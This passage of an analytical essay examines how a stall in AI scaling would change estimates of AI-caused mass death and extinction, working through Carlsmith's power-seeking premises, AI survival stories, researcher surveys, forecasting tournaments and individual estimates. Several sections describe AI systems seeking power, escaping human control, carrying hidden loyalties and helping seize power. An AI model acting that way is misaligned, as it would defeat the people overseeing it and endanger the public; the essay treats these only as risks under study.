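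Existing systems can contribute to every harm on this list, so the accumulative route depends least on further progress. As a rough example, suppose a major war, pandemic or financial crisis has a 2% chance of occurring each year, and society fails to recover from 1% of such shocks. The yearly chance of collapse is then 0.02%. If distrust and failing institutions raised that 1% to 5%, the yearly chance of collapse would rise to 0.1%. Nobody can measure these numbers, and it would be hard to say how much of the increase was due to AI. The argument also depends on harms building up faster than people repair them, although societies have recovered from propaganda, mass unemployment and world wars.

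A small group could also use AI to seize power, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI that did their work could remove this protection. The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI loyal only to him, someone at a developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government later uses, or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

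The most extreme version of an AI-enabled seizure of power needs stronger AI, and robots able to do much of the work of an army. But existing models can read millions of messages for signs of dissent, produce propaganda and break into weakly defended networks. These abilities could make an ordinary coup more likely to succeed or an existing dictatorship harder to overthrow. The resulting repression or civil war could cause mass death. A permanent dictatorship would leave only a few people in control. If no stronger models were built, the spread of open-weight models would weaken the advantage of sole access, but it would also make other kinds of misuse easier.

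### The view that society can cope

Many people expect society to manage all of this, including some who fear superintelligence most. They accept that AI short of superintelligence will cause serious problems, such as deepfakes and lost jobs, but think people can respond afterwards and correct their mistakes. If a superintelligence escaped human control, people would get no second attempt. Someone with this view could be almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone and still be relieved if AI progress stalled permanently.

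A stall would make the risks easier to manage, because governments could write rules for a technology that stayed much the same. Many past technologies became safer after accidents showed what was wrong with them.

This view is weakened by the fact that people can learn from a disaster only after it has happened. Humanity could recover from a pandemic that killed 100 million people, but the lessons would come too late for the victims. Defences also develop unevenly, and people who have already downloaded a model can keep using it even if governments later ban it. It is therefore much more plausible that people will cope well enough to avoid extinction than that they will prevent existing AI from causing mass death.

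### Mass harm and extinction

The table gives rough judgments about what could happen if AI never became more capable than it was in late 2026.

| Route | Mass death | Extinction or permanent loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Possible through a long failure of essential services | Very unlikely |
| Biological weapons | Possible, especially with help to trained teams | Very unlikely |
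| Chemical weapons | Unlikely on a very large scale | Almost impossible |
| Agents escaping control | Possible through accidental or deliberate damage | Probably needs stronger AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | Unlikely | Needs AI that can do most human work |
| Accumulating harms | Possible if they worsen another crisis | Possible only in combination with other causes |
| AI-assisted seizure of power | Possible through repression or war | Permanent rule by a few might be possible, but the strongest version needs better AI |

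The risk of mass death does not depend on continued scaling, and if scaling stalled, the risk would probably rise for some years as cheap copies of the best models spread without safeguards. Biological weapons seem the most dangerous route because one successful attack could kill millions of people, though the evidence on how much current models would help an attacker is poor. The risk might later fall if defenders used the time well. Measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for new diseases and installing security fixes quickly would be worthwhile even if AI progress stopped.

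Extinction differs from other catastrophes because almost every route to it requires either abilities that existing systems lack or several other disasters at once. A nuclear war or engineered pandemic that AI helped to cause might kill a large share of humanity, but some people would probably survive. Extinction caused by existing systems is hard to rule out, but nothing in the evidence from 2026 makes it likely.

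## How published risk estimates depend on scaling

If existing systems are very unlikely to cause human extinction, a high estimate of that risk must depend on a forecast of stronger AI. Few published estimates include an explicit forecast. People usually give their "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster, as a single percentage, and readers compare the percentages as though everyone had answered the same question.

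### Three kinds of estimate

Some estimates are unconditional and give the probability of catastrophe by a certain date, whatever happens before then. Others assume that someone builds advanced AI, or that AI progress continues. A person with consistent beliefs would give a different number in each case.

In the toy example from the first section, much stronger AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 without a stall and a 15% chance with one, and its arrival brought a 20% chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control. A forecaster who accepts these numbers and thinks a stall is 40% likely would put the chance of arrival by 2035 at 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 15% = 36%, and the risk by 2035 at a fifth of that, or about 7%.

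| Estimate | Now | Once a stall is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2035 | 7.2% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2035, if progress continues | 10% | 10%, but the condition is false |
| Catastrophe, if much stronger AI arrives | 20% | 20% |

Three people who shared these beliefs could publish estimates of 7%, 10% and 20% and seem to disagree. To convert one estimate into another, a reader would need to know how likely the person who gave it thinks a stall in scaling is, and how likely they think advanced AI is with and without a stall. Published estimates seldom include these probabilities.

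Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects a permanent loss of control "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing only a "meaningful risk" of such a loss "in the very near term". The statements are consistent because the second allows for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence soon. A stall in scaling would therefore weaken the second statement but not the first.

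### Carlsmith's six premises

The six-premise argument mentioned in the first section shows most clearly what a stall would change. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems with faulty aims would seize power by 2070 and so destroy humanity's long-term potential. He considered systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or persuasion; they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans; and they understand what gaining power over people would do for them.

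Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The last column gives a reason for doubt that Carlsmith mentions or that follows from his discussion.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised programs may do the same work |
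| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most power-seeking |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | People may respond to earlier warnings |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | People may stop it after the first disasters |
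| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI might create a good future |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that do not fit all the premises.

Only the first premise is a forecast of when the technology will exist, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) calls the corresponding premise "timelines". Carlsmith based the 65% on his forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked. One report he cites, by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, forecasts when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. His figure therefore reflects expectations about scaling, though he never states them as a premise.

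If a stall cut the probability of the first premise to 30% and changed nothing else, the total would fall to about 2.4%. The probabilities of the other five premises multiply to about 7.9%, which is the risk given that the systems can be built. Carlsmith writes that his estimate would be higher for a later date or if he assumed that advanced systems exist, and that his main arguments do not require the systems to arrive within any particular period.

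In May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, but setting the first to 100% would raise their product only to 7.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about some of the others, or about disasters the premises don't cover.

A stall could also change the other premises. Carlsmith expects an AI's aims to be especially hard to control "in a paradigm akin to current machine learning", where developers select for measured behaviour without directly choosing the system's objectives. A different paradigm might make the third premise more or less likely. A delay would give researchers more time to work on alignment and more accidents to learn from. The fifth premise depends partly on how quickly capabilities rise, so a compute overhang could make it more likely. The table below shows two invented sets of changes.

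| Case | Premise 1 | Other five together | Risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's figures from 2021 | 65% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Stall, nothing else changes | 30% | 7.9% | 2.4% |
| Stall, people prepare well (premises 3 and 5 fall to 30%) | 30% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Stall, successor is harder to control (premise 3 rises to 60%, premise 5 to 55%) | 30% | 16.3% | 4.9% |

In the last case, the more dangerous successor cancels nearly all of the protection that the stall provided.

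The first premise also requires less than general superhuman ability. If progress stalled after AI had passed Carlsmith's threshold in hacking or research, that premise would still be true, and the stall would lower the risk only by making the other premises less likely.

These figures are very uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the total risk ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A stall's effect on the first premise is easier to estimate than the total risk.

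### "AI survival stories"

Philosophers have also worked from the other direction and asked how humanity might survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of four survival stories, one of these premises turns out to be false:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
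- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has destructive goals.

A technical plateau in this sense is much more than a stall in scaling. It would have to last for the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider, and AI would have to remain too weak for terrorists to use it to destroy humanity.

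They give three reasons for doubting that such a barrier exists. First, AI systems of roughly human ability could set off an intelligence explosion. Second, superintelligence may not be necessary, because millions of human-level AIs in control of weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous enough. Third, they think progress so far, including the scaling laws, suggests that human-level AI is on its way.

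Only the last reason would be much weaker if scaling stalled. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the objections that scaling cannot produce planning ability and that human-made data may run out, and reply that these may matter more over the next few decades than over millennia. They also consider whether "more intelligent than humans" has a clear meaning, since intelligence combines many abilities that may not add up to one quantity. But a machine that had the same thoughts as a person a trillion times faster would be formidable under any definition.

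To get a probability, they treat the stories as layers of protection that must all fail. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each layer holds, given that the earlier ones have failed, then:

**P(doom) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)**

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all of them fail is 6.25%. That figure rises to about 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of working, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. For chances between 5% and 25% per layer, Cappelen and colleagues give a range of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75 to the fourth power).

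They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Even someone who gave the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% would need more than 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to bring the risk below 5%.

Their "alignment fan" is an imaginary person who gives the layers 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, for a P(doom) of 21.6%. If this person responded to a stall by raising the chance of a technical plateau from 10% to 30%, P(doom) would fall to 16.8%. To get it below 5% by changing only that chance, they would need to be about 79% confident that the barrier would last for thousands of years, which a stall of a decade or two could hardly justify.

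A funding collapse does not clearly belong to any of the stories. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that science needs money and talent as well as workable ideas, which makes technical and cultural plateaus harder to tell apart. No past AI winter lasted nearly as long as the period they consider.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about the future of AI four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, taken in 2023, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. The survey included several questions about catastrophe. In the table, "extinction" means "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and HLMI is high-level machine intelligence, machines that can do every task better and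 more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | Condition or date | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction | None | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction | None | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction | Within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| The long-run result is extremely bad, for example extinction | HLMI exists at some point | 9.0% | 5% |

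Respondents gave higher estimates for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one case of the second and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the estimates. Assuming that HLMI exists should also raise the risk, unless weaker AI is more dangerous, but the mean was lower. Anyone who used such differences to infer the effect of a stall would probably be measuring the effect of the wording.

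The mean was less than two percentage points lower with the 100-year deadline. If the groups were comparable, respondents expected most of the danger within a century, so a stall of ten or twenty years might delay much of it but remove little.

The surveys' forecasts of when HLMI will arrive have a condition related to scaling. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." A war over Taiwan would presumably count, but it is unclear whether a financial crash would, and a plateau reached through ordinary research probably would not. Under this condition, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. A separate question about automating every occupation had no such condition, and the corresponding year was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, though they thought it conceivable that respondents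 expected science to be disrupted.

The fourth survey, taken in December 2024, was published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the forecast date for HLMI had moved to 2042. On the extinction question that set no date or condition, the median had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Across all three extinction questions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so a slightly different sample could have produced a lower median. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and people at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

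In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a Harvard book talk the same question, but told them to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." This assumption rules out a government limit, but not a shortage of data or money. The median answer among 89 people rose from the 40–60% range before the talk to the 60–80% range after it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the assumption may have raised the answers. The choice of audience may also have raised them, since these people had come to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

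### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. It asked for unconditional estimates from experts and from superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting shorter-term questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. FRI counted a fall in the population to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction.

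The superforecasters thought AGI was about 75% likely by 2100, so their low figure must come mostly from doubt that AGI would kill everyone, not from expecting a permanent plateau. A stall would therefore change their estimate very little in absolute terms. Their record is also a weak guide here, because nobody has yet been able to check a superforecaster's predictions about events 78 years ahead.

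In a smaller follow-up study, FRI brought together sceptics of AI risk and people concerned about it. The sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. But over 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or a severe collapse in population or well-being, not far below the concerned group's 40%. Much of the disagreement was about how soon the danger would come, and a stall in scaling would change that timing.

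FRI's 2026 panel forecast when AGI would arrive, using a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), FRI reports a median estimate of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median date is 2050. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore about 80% × 50% = 40%, rather than the 50% that the date alone would suggest. The figure is approximate because medians from a group do not multiply exactly.

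The 10% median from the AI Impacts survey already includes each respondent's doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive, so multiplying it by that 40% to get a 4% risk by 2050 would count those doubts twice. The correct calculation would multiply the 40% by an estimate of the risk if AGI arrives, from people using the same definition of AGI.

The event being forecast matters as much as the condition attached to the forecast. In late spring 2026, FRI asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Most people would survive such a catastrophe, and existing systems might be able to contribute to it, so a stall in scaling would probably reduce its risk by a smaller proportion than it would reduce the risk of extinction.

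The AI Futures Project, by contrast, assumes in its forecasts of advanced AI that progress is as fast as feasible. An agreement to slow down would violate that assumption, but a chip shortage would not, because it would change what is feasible. The assumption is therefore compatible with the taper that Kokotajlo expects after this decade. Anyone who quotes the project's dates as unconditional predictions leaves out the chance that people will choose to slow down.

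### Individual estimates

The most widely reported estimate of 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. After a colleague resigned in September, he wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." This was his own view, not an official Anthropic figure, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*.

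Hubinger stated no condition, so his 10% figure should already account for the chance he gives to a stall. But Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he considers the risk from existing models low. Nearly all of his estimate must therefore come from new systems that developers would have to build within ten years. This makes it more sensitive to a stall than almost any other published figure. In the earlier table of yearly probabilities, a plateau in 2028 cut the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 64% to 24%. If Hubinger's risk fell in the same proportion, 10% would become just under 4%.

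Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but said that nobody knows how to estimate it. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports the interview. Axios reports that he earlier estimated the risk at 10–20%, with no time frame. Together, the two estimates would put at least half of the risk in the next ten years, though Hinton probably did not intend such precision.

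Other figures are harder to use because they come without a date or condition, so readers cannot tell whether a ten-year stall should change them. Axios reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could cover much more than extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the nonprofit Palisade Research's interviews with current and former laboratory staff. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The interviewers found people through their own contacts and say that the sample is not representative.

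### Risk given a stall

None of these surveys, and apparently no others, asked how large the risk would be if scaling stalled. Grace and colleagues came close with two questions, one of which asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, but Grace and colleagues did not ask how this would have affected the risk.

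The other asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. So most did not think slower progress would improve humanity's prospects. But they were weighing the benefits of AI as well as the risks, and they were asked about a slower pace, not a stall.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, with separate questions about methods and risk. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% gave both answers. As in the AAAI survey, doubts about current methods were common, and the overlap suggests that researchers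 can have such doubts without expecting a long wait for AGI. On risk, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. The published results do not show how many of them also thought a breakthrough was necessary.

A better survey would ask each person how likely a stall is, and how likely extinction is by 2035 and by 2100, with and without a stall. It should also specify the cause of the stall, since a respondent might reasonably fear a funding crash less than a plateau during which companies kept buying chips.

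The table lists what the main estimates assume. The last column is partly a matter of interpretation, because it describes what people left unsaid.

| Source | Event and estimate | Date | Stated condition | Unstated assumption about scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI: 5%, later over 10% | 2070 | None overall | Progress fast enough for a 65% chance of the necessary systems |
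| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy: 0.01% to about 81% in their examples | A few thousand years | None overall | A stall of decades matters little |
| Grace and colleagues, extinction | Extinction or similar disempowerment: median 5% | None, or 100 years | None | Whatever each respondent expects |
| Grace and colleagues, impact of HLMI | Extremely bad long-run outcome: median 5% | None | HLMI exists at some point | None about timing, perhaps that HLMI resembles current AI |
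| Grace and colleagues, arrival of HLMI | HLMI is feasible: 50% | 2047 | No major disruption to science | Probably no war or deep funding crash |
| Portfolio, on the 2024 survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment: median 10% | None | None | Whatever each respondent expects |
| Kestin and Soares | Extinction or similar disempowerment: median about 50%, then 70% | None | Companies largely unimpeded from outside | No lasting technical or financial barrier |
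| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Extinction caused by AI: median 3% (experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) | 2100 | None | Expectations formed before ChatGPT |
| FRI's 2026 panel | Agreement that AGI exists: 80%, or about 40% by 2050 | 2100 | The median date of 2050 assumes AGI before 2100 | Whatever each panellist expects |
| AI Futures Project | Arrival of advanced AI | Varies | Progress as fast as feasible | Its forecasts of chips and money are roughly right |
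| Hubinger | AI kills all humans: over 10% | About 2036 | None | AI becomes far more capable within ten years |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans: about 10% | About 2036 | None | AI may soon be smarter than people |
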